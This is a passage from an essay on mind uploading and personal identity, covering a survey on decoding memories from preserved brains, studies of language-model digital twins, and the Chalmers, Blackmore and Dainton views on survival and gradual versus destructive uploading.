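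Neuroscientists disagree about what it means to store a memory. According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists tend to think of a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think more abstractly of computations that circuits perform. A scanner might detect strengthened synapses in a preserved brain, but if a memory is a pattern of activity, someone would have to work out from the scan what activity the circuits used to produce.

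Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists' opinions in *What are memories made of?* In 2024 they invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and researchers with abstracts at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the memory group (12.1% of those reached) and 279 from the conference group (7.3%).

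Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Fewer thought that anyone could read them. Asked whether it would be possible in theory to recover at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain down to its molecules, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. Respondents then estimated some probabilities, assuming that technicians had carried out aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation perfectly:

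| Claim about the preserved brain | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| It holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Someone could in theory use it to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memory behaviour, given recordings of activity only from other members of the species | 40% |
| The same, given recordings from the animal's own brain cells | 62% |

The 41% lies between two clusters of answers, around 10% and 75%. The memory researchers' median was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but there were too few memory researchers for the difference to be statistically significant.

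The gap between 40% and 62% roughly measures how much neuroscientists think recordings from the living brain would add. Without such recordings, people who preserve their brains now would have to rely on the less promising kind of emulation. They would also wait a long time, since the median respondent gave even odds of a human brain emulation by about 2125.

All these estimates are for ideal conditions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that body donors usually go without blood flow for a time before their brains can be preserved, which can kill cells and destroy synapses. So the survey doesn't address Chalmers's worry about what a person loses in dying. With such low response rates, people interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply, although the invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory. One of the three organizers works for the European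 Biostasis Foundation, which promotes cryonics.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also mention that when mature neurons from the hippocampus get cold, their dendritic spines (small bumps where many synapses sit) disappear, then return in the same places when the neurons warm up. A rewarmed brain might therefore restore its own spines, but engineers who scanned it cold would have to work out where the spines had been. This means a brain could be preserved well enough to wake the person but not well enough to upload them. Chemically fixing the brain before cooling it should avoid this problem, but it would remove any realistic hope of waking the person.

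### Whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein

Most people do not preserve their brains, and some who plan to will die in ways that make it impossible. Chalmers considers reconstructive uploading for these people. A superintelligence would rebuild the person from brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings and the testimony of people who knew them. He thinks it could perhaps reconstruct much of the person from these records, because human brains share a common structure and even limited information narrows the possibilities. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might in principle produce something close to a functional isomorph.

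A superintelligence cannot recover what the records do not contain. Suppose that as a boy Einstein saw a kite caught in a tree, never mentioned it, and remembered it all his life. Many possible brains would fit his letters and films equally well, some with this memory and some without it. The superintelligence could pick the most probable one, but some of the rebuilt person's memories would then be guesses.

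Chalmers asks whether the reconstruction would be Einstein if it really were a functional isomorph of him. On the pessimistic view, this is at best like a copy of Einstein surviving, while on the optimistic view it is like Einstein waking from a long coma. In 2012 Chalmers acknowledged that he had meant the question as a homage to Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981). Hofstadter imagines a book that describes Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, so that a patient reader could calculate what Einstein would have said to a new question. The imagined book already contains a complete description of the brain, while a superintelligence working from letters and films would have to produce one first.

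Chalmers does not think that reconstruction needs a new theory of survival. If the records are brain scans, it is ordinary uploading with a delay, except that the original person may have gone on living in the meantime. A reader can therefore carry over their earlier verdicts:

- If people survive nondestructive uploading, perhaps through fission, they survive reconstruction too.
- If they survive destructive but not nondestructive uploading, because a person survives as their closest continuer, they can survive reconstruction once the original is gone.
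- If they survive neither, they probably do not survive reconstruction.

Chalmers adds that much the same options plausibly apply to other kinds of records, but this is less clear, because psychological theories require a person's later mental states to come from the earlier ones in the right way. A brain scan copies the structures that held Einstein's memories. A letter contains only what he chose to tell someone, and a friend's recollection has passed through another person's mind. The less the records contain, the more of the rebuilt mind comes from general knowledge about human beings. If the superintelligence guessed that Einstein had once seen a kite in a tree and happened to be right, the new person would have a true belief about Einstein's childhood, but Einstein's experience would not have caused it. So an optimist about scans could reasonably deny that anyone survives through testimony,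 or say they survive only to a small degree.

The argument from gradual uploading does not directly support survival through reconstruction, because nobody replaces Einstein's brain part by part and no stream of consciousness connects him to the person who wakes up. Reconstruction is therefore at least as doubtful a way to survive as destructive uploading.

### The same reconstruction would be of my twin

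In the 2010 article, but not the 2014 chapter, Chalmers raises a further worry about his imagined exact twin, who is a different person. If a superintelligence built an upload that matched Chalmers, the upload would also match the twin, so it is hard to see how it could be Chalmers. On the face of it, he says, it is more like a new twin waking up.

A defender of reconstruction can reply that the upload was made from scans of Chalmers's brain, so it would be causally connected to Chalmers and not to the twin, even if their scans were exactly alike. Chalmers is not fully satisfied with this reply, because he does not find it easy to see how choosing one of two identical scans over the other could result in wholly different people.

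Causes do settle some questions of this kind. Photographs of identical twins may be impossible to tell apart, but each shows the twin who stood in front of the camera. If Chalmers and his twin swam in the sea on different days and have exactly similar memories of it, each remembers his own swim, because that swim caused his memory. Psychological theorists already need causation to explain why the twin is not Chalmers, so they can use it to defend reconstruction without making up a special rule.

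But a photograph of a person is not the person, so this shows only that causes can settle whom a record is about. Suppose a hospital keeps both scans on a system that saves space by storing identical files only once, and years later someone runs the file. If the file's history leads back to both brains, the defender may have to say that two people have survived as one. If it leads back only to the brain whose scan was saved first, then who wakes up depends on the order in which a technician saved two identical files. Neither answer is contradictory, but it would be strange for someone's survival to depend on how a hospital stores its files.

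Gradual uploading doesn't face the same problem. If surgeons replaced Chalmers's neurons one at a time with chips whose settings they had copied from the twin, the person at the end would presumably still be Chalmers, because his thinking would have continued throughout. It seems not to matter that the settings came from the twin. In reconstruction, no thinking continues, and only the source of the information connects the upload to one twin rather than the other.

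Nobody has a perfect twin, but sparse records create a similar problem. Countless possible people could have left the same letters and home videos, and identical twins share almost all their genes. The causal reply still explains whose letters they were, but it does not make the reconstruction any more like their writer than like those other possible people.

### How well models now imitate particular people

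Researchers already use records to build language models that imitate particular people, mostly for social science and policy research. These models, called digital twins, are not meant to be complete copies. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a digital twin should be close enough to the person that a similar person could have behaved the same way. That may be enough for polling, but survival requires more than the existence of a similar person.

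Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the most detailed tests, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated these measures two weeks later.

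The team then gave a language model the information about one person at a time and told it to imitate them. In the latest version of the study the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They withheld the person's answer to each question they were testing, and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, they compared the predictions with what each person had actually answered:

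| How the prediction was made | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not perfectly predict their own answers, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. With an interview and survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prediction and that target. The extra information did not help on the economic games, where the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.21 for the participants' second attempt.

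*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results when digital twins were tested on new material. The researchers built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. On a scale where random answers score 0.629 and perfect ones score 1, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts per person scored 0.746, which was not significantly different. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20, somewhat better than the 0.145 for demographic facts alone.

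Even a perfect score would not make a digital twin a functional isomorph, because its parts do not correspond to the person's neurons. In the study by Park and colleagues, the same model imitates all 1,052 people, and only its input text changes. For comparison, the team trained decision trees, a simple statistical method, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Using each person's demographic facts and other survey answers, the trees got 72.6% right, almost the same as Claude, and nobody would think that a set of decision trees was the person whose opinions it predicted. Chalmers's arguments about replacing neurons therefore give no reason to think that a digital twin shares the person's experiences.

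The tests also cover only a small part of what makes someone recognizable. In discussing earlier results from Park's group, *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching recorded answers does not show that a simulation could pass for the person in conversation, convince people who know them intimately, or stay like them over time.

None of this refutes Chalmers, who was thinking of a superintelligence that models a brain using far richer records than a two-hour interview. But the studies show that a system can predict someone's opinions well and still be far from anything he would count as an isomorph.

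### How to get reconstructed

Chalmers ends his discussion of uploading by pointing out that our successors may not want to rebuild all the billions of people who have lived, or even all those who left records. He considers leaving money in a bank account, with compound interest, to pay for the work, but he doubts that our financial system will matter after an intelligence explosion. His own strategy is to write about the singularity and uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

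## Further facts, deflation and what matters in survival

Biological and psychological theorists disagree about whether Dave survives as DigiDave, but they agree that there is a fact of the matter. In his 2010 article, Chalmers asks what kind of fact this could be. Suppose someone knew the physical state of Dave's brain and of the computer at every moment, every causal connection between the two, and everything Dave and DigiDave thought and felt at each time. Would that be enough to know whether Dave had survived?

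The same question arises about ordinary sleep. Dave falls into a dreamless sleep at midnight, and at seven someone wakes up in his bed with his body and his memories. Nearly everyone would say this is Dave, even though his stream of consciousness stopped during the night, as it does in destructive uploading. So anyone with a view about uploading also has to explain why the person who wakes up is Dave.

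### What complete knowledge might leave open

Chalmers thinks there is at least an intuition that a complete description of the scan and the upload leaves open whether Dave survives. The description seems to fit equally well with Dave waking up in the computer and with Dave dying and someone else waking up with his memories. It also seems that only one of these is true, and that Dave would very much like to know which. On what Chalmers calls the further-fact view, knowing the physical and mental facts leaves some facts about survival open.

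The mental facts in the record are facts about particular times. They would include Dave's last thought before midnight and his first sensation at seven, but not whether one experience flowed into another. Chalmers leaves out such connections because he thinks that if we knew a single stream of consciousness ran from one time to another, there would no longer really be a question about whether the person survived. Including them would still not settle what happened to Dave overnight, because no stream of consciousness runs through a dreamless sleep.

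The further-fact view is compatible with any of the usual theories of survival. A psychological theorist who accepts it can say that a person survives exactly when there is psychological continuity, and that anyone who knew this and all the facts about Dave could work out whether he survived. She would add that we cannot learn from the facts about Dave which theory is true.

Chalmers then distinguishes two versions of the view. The epistemological version is about knowledge and says only that the physical and mental facts leave the question open. The ontological version is about reality. It adds that survival involves something nonphysical, such as a self that is separate from the body. This gives three positions, which parallel the three he distinguishes for consciousness:

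| Position | Do the physical and mental facts leave survival open? | Does survival involve anything nonphysical? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-A reductionism | No | No |
| Type-B reductionism | Yes | No |
| Entity dualism | Yes | Yes |

A type-A reductionist thinks that once we know Dave's brain stayed alive and his memories lasted until morning, no question remains about whether he woke up. A type-B reductionist thinks we could still reasonably wonder, even though nothing was involved except Dave's body and mind. An entity dualist thinks that Dave's nonphysical self either survived the night or did not.

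Chalmers bases his argument on the weaker, epistemological version and does not assume nonphysical selves. But he says in a footnote that he thinks anyone who accepts the epistemological version should also accept the ontological one. So if he came to believe that the question about Dave was really open, he would probably also come to believe in a nonphysical self.

Even if a nonphysical self existed, Chalmers would not know from that whether to upload. Such a self might stay with the living brain, go wherever the person's memories and character go, or vanish whenever consciousness stops. Biological and psychological theorists could therefore still disagree, but about when a self persists rather than what survival is.

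### Parfit's case against a separate self

Derek Parfit, who introduced the term "further fact", argued that such facts would require a separately existing self, and that science and certain thought experiments make it implausible that we have one. In one kind of thought experiment, a machine replaces anywhere from a few to nearly all of a traveller's cells with new matter. If survival had to be all or nothing, the traveller would cease to exist at some particular number of replaced cells, though nothing else important would change at that point.

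Chalmers does not see why an entity dualist, who believes in a nonphysical self, has to say that survival is all or nothing. Such a dualist could allow, for example, that a person survives fission without being identical to either of the resulting people. Chalmers also doubts that science counts more heavily against nonphysical selves than against nonphysical properties of experience, which Parfit appears to accept. He says that in both cases the further facts had better not interfere with the laws of physics, and that it is not clear why they would have to.

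The point about science will reassure only people who already accept property dualism. The point about fission also has a drawback. A nonphysical self is appealing partly because it would mean there is a yes or no answer to whether Dave will wake up. If the self can partly survive, or survive as two people, there may be no such answer.

Chalmers concludes that a further-fact view could be true, since nothing we know rules it out. If it is true, he does not know what survival depends on, or therefore whether people survive destructive or reconstructive uploading. But he thinks it very likely that a continuous stream of consciousness would be enough for survival, which is good reason to be optimistic about gradual uploading. If the stream splits, he would treat the case like that of a worm dividing in two, and thinks we could reasonably say that the person survives as both later people.

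### Edenic survival

Although Chalmers firmly believes in further facts about consciousness, he is undecided about further facts about survival. He explains that we are certain that we are conscious, but not that we survive over time in the sense that would leave a further question open. When Dave wakes up, he can doubt whether he was the person having experiences yesterday, while he can't doubt that he is having them now. He remembers going to bed, but a new self that had taken over his brain overnight would remember that too.

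Awret summarises Chalmers as concluding that the further-fact view is justified for consciousness but probably not for identity. Chalmers goes less far in the 2010 article, where he is not sure whether the further-fact view or the deflationary view of survival is correct.

Chalmers calls the deep kind of survival that we seem to believe in "Edenic survival", a name that comes from his earlier work on colour. An apple looks as if its surface has a simple, primitive redness. Science gives us reason to doubt that anything has such a property, but we still call apples red, and we now mean something like whatever property makes them look that way to us. Chalmers imagines that in the Garden of Eden apples really did have primitive redness, and people had a primitive kind of survival, in which the same self simply continued to exist.

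On the deflationary view, there is no Edenic survival, although we still think as if there were. The question about Dave seemed to remain open only because we assumed there was a fact about Edenic survival to discover. This is much the same position as type-A reductionism. Once we know how the person who wakes up is related biologically, psychologically and causally to the person who went to bed, there is nothing more to find out.

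### Uploading compared with waking up

Chalmers combines deflation with pluralism. Each of our biological, psychological and causal links to a later person is a reason to care what happens to that person, but none counts as *the* relation of survival or settles the matter alone. Parfit is also a deflationist, but he singles out a certain kind of psychological and causal continuity as what matters. Chalmers does not see why anyone who has given up on Edenic survival should still favour that relation over the others.

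For a deflationist, an ordinary night and a destructive upload have a lot in common:

| Connection between before and after | Dreamless sleep | Destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological similarity | Yes | Yes |
| Biological connection | Yes | No |
| Unbroken stream of consciousness | No | No |
| Edenic survival | No | No |

The only difference between uploading and ordinary waking is the biological connection. Chalmers allows that this connection may have some value, so ordinary waking might be better than uploading. But he warns against confusing its loss with the loss of Edenic survival, which we never had. He concludes that the difference in value is "at worst a small one".

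This last step needs more support than Chalmers gives it. If nobody survives in the Edenic sense, losing Edenic survival is no reason for Dave to fear uploading. But it doesn't follow that the remaining difference between uploading and going to sleep is small. Someone might value being the same living animal more than keeping her memories. Since Chalmers doesn't claim that any relation is privileged, he has not shown that she is mistaken, and for her uploading could be much worse than going to sleep.

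On the deflationary view, questions about survival become questions about how much we should value certain futures, and Chalmers does not know whether these have objective answers. He is inclined to think that continuity of consciousness provides much of the value we are looking for, and that causal and psychological continuity may provide a reasonable amount of it. So on this view he considers gradual uploading close to as good as ordinary survival, and destructive, nondestructive and reconstructive uploading reasonably close. If BioDave and DigiDave both exist, BioDave may have the better claim to be Dave because people currently attach some extra value to physical and biological continuity. Chalmers allows that people might, and perhaps should, change their values so that the two count equally as Dave.

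Chalmers says the deflationary view can be described pessimistically, as meaning that we never survive from moment to moment, or optimistically, as meaning that this is how our community lives and "it is not so bad". On the optimistic description, people may have thought that life was worth living only if they survived in the Edenic sense, but life still has value without it, and we survive in other ways that are enough for the future to matter.

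In a footnote, Chalmers describes a view between the two, on which a person survives in the Edenic sense only as long as a single stream of consciousness lasts. Dave would survive all day and then cease to exist when he fell into dreamless sleep. Chalmers does not endorse this view but says he is not entirely unsympathetic to it. It has two odd consequences for uploading. A patient who stayed awake throughout gradual uploading would survive the surgery, then cease to exist the next time the silicon brain fell into dreamless sleep, and Dave would have no more reason to fear destructive uploading than to fear dreamless sleep.

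### Blackmore on living without a lasting self

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2012), in *She won't be me*, accepts the claim that we never survive from moment to moment or from day to day, but she objects to calling it pessimistic and finds it "rather liberating and thrilling". On her view, a human body produces many short-lived selves over its lifetime. Each seems to itself to have a continuous stream of experiences, and imagines that it had the experiences it remembers. The selves resemble one another because they share a body, with its memories, habits and skills.

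Following Parfit, she calls this a bundle theory of the self, as opposed to an ego theory, on which a continuing subject has the experiences. She thinks there can be long gaps with no self, and that several selves can exist at once. Mindfulness may keep one self going for a long time, while distractions quickly bring a new one. After looking out of the window partway through the article, she writes as a new self, grateful to an earlier one for making the coffee on her desk.

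Dreamless sleep is not a special problem for Blackmore. She thinks many selves have already come and gone in Dave's body before he goes to bed, so the one that ends at midnight is one of many. She still talks about "I" and "my" opinions, and answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that those opinions come from the body, which did the reading and had the conversations, and that each new self finds itself holding them.

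Blackmore says she does not have to care about future selves, but gives several reasons to do so. She has projects that only later selves can finish. Being kind now encourages a habit of kindness that later selves may continue. She would also like people to be happy, and the person who wakes up tomorrow is someone she can easily help. So when she decides whether to drink a last glass of wine or leave the washing up, she considers that someone else will have the headache or the dishes.

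These are good reasons, but she would have the same reasons to help anyone else. Tomorrow's self differs from a neighbour mainly in that Blackmore has much more influence over her. Most people's concern for their own future is different. If Dave learns that the man who wakes up tomorrow will be in agony, he will be frightened as well as sorry for him. Blackmore could say that this fear rests on an illusion, and she reports that after many years of practice, her way of caring for future selves seems natural to her.

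The idea that people would be better off without the illusion is old. In *So It Goes*, David Velleman tries to understand the Buddhist thought that belief in an enduring self is a cause of suffering. He notes that Parfit professed to share this attitude, while other philosophers who think that we construct our selves, including Christine Korsgaard and Daniel Dennett, consider doing so an achievement to be proud of. These philosophers could agree with much of what Blackmore says about how selves arise without wanting to be rid of them.

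Others have come to find the view natural by reflecting on their own past. Cold Takes' *What counts as death* defends what it calls "constant replacement" by observing that the person one was ten years ago can feel like someone else whose memories one happens to have. The blogger suggests that one is related in the same way, though to a much smaller degree, to the person one will be in a minute. But this supports gradual change better than constant replacement. If ten years make a person largely someone else, a minute makes almost no difference, and one could just as well conclude that a person survives the minute almost completely.

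Blackmore doubts that uploading is likely, and expects biological humans to merge gradually with machines, as they already do by relying on phones and search engines. Still, her view implies that if a computer can construct fleeting selves as a brain does, things will seem much the same after an upload as they do now. None of those selves will be her, but she holds that the self who finished her article was not the one who started it either. She thinks the more important question is whether future selves will be happy.

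### Dainton on consciousness across a night's sleep

Barry Dainton thinks that people do survive, through continuity of consciousness. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, begin with a puzzle from Bernard Williams. A machine swaps two people's memories and characters, and then someone tortures one of the bodies. It seems that each person has moved to the other's body, so each should hope that the torturer chooses the body they have left. But suppose someone tells you only that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that a machine will first erase your memories and give you someone else's. You would still be afraid, though this is the same procedure described from one person's side.

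Dainton and Bayne distinguish psychological continuity, the causal links between beliefs, memories and intentions, from phenomenal continuity, the links between experiences. They think phenomenal continuity is what matters for identity, so you are right to be afraid if your experience continues without a break in your old body while a machine changes your memories.

A theory like this has a problem with sleep. According to a review of Dainton's 2008 book *The Phenomenal Self*, he starts from the intuition that an uninterrupted stream of consciousness belongs to one self. But sleep interrupts the stream, and we don't think a new person wakes up each morning. He therefore defines a subject by its capacity for experience, which it has even when it isn't experiencing anything.

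In his contribution to the symposium he extends the idea of continuity to include what would have happened in other circumstances. As Chalmers summarises it, two states on either side of a sleep are C-continuous if and only if they would have been part of a single stream of consciousness had the systems in between been conscious throughout. Suppose Dave's last thought at midnight was about the washing up, and his first sensation at seven was the sound of an alarm. If he had lain awake all night, his experience would have run continuously from one to the other, so the two states are C-continuous and Dave survives the night.

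On Dainton's account, gradual uploading preserves Dave because there is always a working brain, part biological and part silicon, that is conscious or could be. Destructive uploading does not preserve him, because once the scanner has destroyed his brain, no system remains that could carry his stream of consciousness on to the computer. Dainton can therefore treat sleep and destructive uploading differently, even though consciousness stops in both.

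The answer is less clear when a brain stops working more completely. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain shows no electrical activity. A brain that cold could not have been conscious, so to apply the test we have to imagine it warmer. An optimist about uploading may ask why we can't also imagine that the stored scan was running. Dainton could reply that the cold brain is still the same machinery that produced the patient's experiences, while the scan needs new machinery. But that reply seems to imply that the patient survives because the brain does, which is closer to a biological theory than Dainton intends.

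### Chalmers's reply to Dainton

Chalmers called continuity of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues. Dainton suggests that this is in tension with Chalmers's sympathy for both the further-fact view and the deflationary view, because if continuity guarantees identity, there are no further facts to know and nothing for the deflationary view to deflate.

Chalmers explains that he meant only that physical facts and facts about mental states at particular times leave the question open. In 2010 he had agreed that knowing about the stream of consciousness would settle it. In his reply he is less sure. Continuity could be our best guide to survival and still be fallible. For example, if someone's brain splits gradually while they are conscious, it may be conceivable that they survive as the left half and equally conceivable that they survive as the right half,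 with the same pattern of experience in both cases.

Even an ordinary stream of consciousness might conceivably pass from one subject to another, and Chalmers's term "q-continuity" leaves that possibility open. So we might know that Dave's experiences were q-continuous all afternoon without knowing that they all belonged to Dave.

Sleep raises a further difficulty. Chalmers thinks we can arguably conceive of Dave surviving the night and of Dave not surviving it. Dainton hopes to close this gap with C-continuity, but that depends on what would have happened if Dave had stayed awake. Chalmers replies that staying awake might have changed who survived. It seems consistent to say that a stream has one subject but would have had two if something had interrupted it. Likewise, there could be two subjects because Dave slept, even though there would have been only one if he had stayed awake.

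A committee that meets all day without a break holds one meeting. If it had adjourned at noon and resumed at two, the minutes might have recorded two. The fact that it would have held only one meeting without the break does not show that it held only one with the break. Whether people are like meetings in this respect is in dispute, but Chalmers needs to show only that the idea is coherent. He admits that he may be wrong and that Dainton has thought more about the matter.

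On the Edenic view, facts about who survives are primitive and cannot be reduced to other facts. Q-continuity could still be a reliable sign of survival, perhaps because a law of nature links the two, but survival would not consist in it. From this perspective, Chalmers suspects that Dainton's view is already somewhat deflationary. If Dave's survival is just a pattern of connections between actual and possible experiences, it is not the deep fact he hoped for.

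The same gap leaves room for hope of surviving destructive uploading. Dainton rules this out, but it is at least conceivable on an Edenic view. It might even be a law of nature that selves follow the kind of psychological connection that a scan preserves. Chalmers is far from sure that they do. He thinks the question may be hard for philosophy and science to resolve, and DigiDave's report could not help, because it would be the same whether or not Dave had survived.

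### The extreme deflationary view

By 2012 Chalmers was a little sceptical of Edenic survival and somewhat more sympathetic to deflation. He distinguishes a moderate deflationary view, like Parfit's, from an extreme one. On both views, many relations connect earlier and later people, and none carries absolute weight. A moderate deflationist thinks each relation gives us some reason to care about the later person. An extreme deflationist thinks we have no special reason to care about one relation rather than another, and that some matter more only in the sense that we happen to care about them more.

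Chalmers finds the extreme view more counterintuitive but leans towards it because he thinks it is more consistent. Moderate deflationists cannot easily explain why memory or a causal connection should give Dave a reason to care about tomorrow's Dave as himself. Chalmers thinks we ordinarily care about such things because we take them as evidence of something like Edenic survival. If there is no Edenic survival, we lose most of our reason to care about them. Similarly, someone might treasure a ring because its engraving seems to show that it belonged to her grandmother. If she learned that her grandmother never owned a ring, she would lose that reason to care about the engraving.

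He suggests that Dainton's theory may have the same problem. If survival is only a kind of continuity, it is not obvious why continuity should matter so much.

A moderate deflationist can suggest that we may believe in Edenic survival because we care about our futures, rather than the reverse. A child with no theory of the self, for example, is still afraid of tomorrow's injection. In his early essay "Personal Identity", Parfit suggested that we might believe the question "Would it be me?" must have an answer partly because we project our emotions onto it. What seems like bafflement about a further fact "may be only the bafflement of our concern". He did not pursue the idea, but if people believe in a lasting self because they are already anxious about the future, giving up the belief need not take away their reason for concern.

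Chalmers could accept this as psychology and still ask what justifies the concern. A child's fear shows that we care, which he never denies, but not that we have a reason to. The moderate deflationist may answer that some concerns need no further justification, and that wanting to avoid one's own pain is one of the best examples. But this answer works only if the pain will be one's own, and deflationists disagree about how much of that idea remains.

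Chalmers says that on the extreme view, concern for one's own future is irrational or at best arational. An arational desire, such as a preference for the sea over the mountains, is one that reason neither supports nor forbids. He says that Blackmore states this view nicely, and that Prinz and McDermott also appear to hold versions of it.

Neither Prinz nor McDermott makes the self his main subject. Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, mainly argues that if Chalmers's reasoning about the singularity were right, it would show that the singularity has already happened. According to Awret, Prinz thinks we are doomed either way but have nothing to worry about, which is what one might expect from someone who saw no special reason to care about his own future. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, is mostly concerned with whether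 machines could go on improving. In his reply on identity, Chalmers does not discuss any particular argument by either man. Among the symposium's contributors, Blackmore states the extreme view most fully.

Chalmers agrees with her that there are other reasons to care about future selves. We can want our projects to succeed, and caring about our future selves may make things better for everyone, as caring about other members of a community does. Unlike her, though, he finds identity-based concern "impossible to abandon", whether or not there are reasons for it, and he expects it to keep functioning in our lives as other arational desires do. When he sets an alarm, for example, he does it for himself, even if he suspects on reflection that no deep fact makes the man who hears it the same person as him.

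### What deflation would mean for someone choosing to upload

If people come to care about their future uploaded selves in much the same way as their future biological selves, Chalmers says, "uploading will be on a par with ordinary biological survival". People already care about the person who will wake up in their body tomorrow, although nothing Edenic connects them to that person. An extreme deflationist can see no deeper reason why this concern should not extend to an upload.

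But this depends on what people come to care about. Suppose Dave thinks about DigiDave and feels only the mild goodwill he has for strangers. A moderate deflationist could tell him that he has reasons to care more, since DigiDave will have his memories and carry out his plans. An extreme deflationist can point to the plans, but has no basis for saying he ought to regard DigiDave's future as his own. On the extreme view, Dave would be no more mistaken than someone who looked forward to their upload's future.

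In 2010 Chalmers said that on the deflationary view destructive uploading is reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival. He based this on relations that "give us some reason" to care about our successors, which is the moderate view. If the extreme view is more consistent, as he came to think in 2012, he can no longer say that uploading is nearly as good for everyone. It will be as good as ordinary survival for people who care about their uploads as they do about their future biological selves, and much worse for people who don't.

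Ralph Weir sees a more general problem for people who want to become posthuman, which means gaining capacities far beyond those humans have now. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, he argues that the usual reasons for wanting this make sense only if identity is a further fact, because only then does personal survival matter. But the usual reasons for thinking it possible assume that identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns. So the view of identity that makes becoming posthuman desirable undermines the usual case that it is possible.

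Chalmers answers both halves of the dilemma. He thinks a further-fact view is compatible with surviving gradual uploading, since a self could persist wherever consciousness is continuous. If there are no further facts, he expects people to go on wanting to survive anyway. An extreme deflationist has to grant Weir something, because on that view Dave's wish to see the future for himself has no rational basis, though neither does his wish to wake up tomorrow.

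## Why gradual uploading is called the safest form

Chalmers has not decided which theory of identity is true, or whether there are deep facts about survival at all, but he still gives advice to people who may have to choose. This is consistent because he can compare the options without settling those questions. If three engineers disagree about how much weight two bridges can carry, but all rate the stone bridge at least as highly as the wooden one, a driver can choose the stone bridge without knowing which engineer is right.

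Chalmers is certain that gradual uploading is the safest form, reasonably confident that people survive it, and unsure whether they survive destructive uploading, though he leans towards optimism. Calling gradual uploading the safest only compares it with other methods, so even someone who thinks every form of uploading is fatal could agree that no other form is safer.

In the 2012 reply, Chalmers puts the comparison more weakly. He says that, insofar as continuity of consciousness is enough for survival, gradual uploading will ensure survival at least as well as destructive uploading, "and quite possibly better". By then he took seriously the idea that selves might continue through the psychological links that a scan preserves, in which case a person would survive either method. He also leaned towards the extreme deflationary view, on which a method can be safer only in the sense of keeping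 more of what a person happens to care about. The 2014 chapter nevertheless reprints "certainly the safest" from 2010.

### How gradual uploading fares on each theory

If the upload is conscious and the technology works, the main theories give these results:

| What survival requires | Gradual uploading | Destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, however caused | Survival | Survival |
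| Being the closest continuer | Survival | Survival |
| A continuing stream of consciousness, or the capacity for one | Survival | Death |
| A living brain | Death | Death |
| A living organism | Survival until the body dies | Death, if the procedure kills the body |

In this table, gradual uploading is at least as good as destructive uploading in every case and better in some, which decision theorists call weak dominance. The same is true on the deflationary view, where Chalmers thinks gradual uploading comes closer to ordinary survival.

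The last row comes from Weber, who points out that many biological theorists do not think an organism needs its brain to survive as the same organism. On their view, the animal survives if surgeons replace only its brain. This won't help someone who wants to leave the body behind, because on the same view the person still dies when the body does.

Destructive uploading would be safer than gradual uploading only if a self could move with the information taken from a scan but could not live in a half-silicon brain. None of the theories above implies this. The ranking is less clear if the upload is not conscious. Destructive uploading would then end the patient's experience at once, while a patient uploaded gradually might spend years with a shrinking inner life and tell everyone that nothing had changed. Some people would be glad of the extra time, and others would prefer the quick death.

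### An illustration with invented numbers

The probabilities here are made up to show how the reasoning works. Suppose Dave thinks an upload has a 0.8 chance of being conscious, whichever method produces it. Independently of that, he gives a 0.5 chance to the view that psychological continuity is enough for survival, 0.3 to the view that survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, and 0.2 to the view that it requires a living brain. If the technology works, his chances of surviving are:

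- gradual uploading: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.64
- destructive uploading: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

But gradual uploading is much harder to carry out. If its probability of technical success is g and that of destructive uploading is d, Dave should choose the gradual form when 0.64g is greater than 0.40d, or when g is more than 62.5% of d. For example, if destructive uploading works 90% of the time, gradual uploading has to work a little over 56% of the time.

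The 0.8 appears on both sides and cancels out. Doubts about consciousness may be a reason not to upload, but here they give Dave no reason to prefer one method to the other. What matters is how he divides his confidence between the psychological view and the stream view:

| Psychological view | Stream view | Living-brain view | Gradual | Destructive | Break-even point for g, as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
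| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 62.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 93.75% |

Someone who is nearly sure of the psychological view should therefore choose whichever procedure works more reliably.

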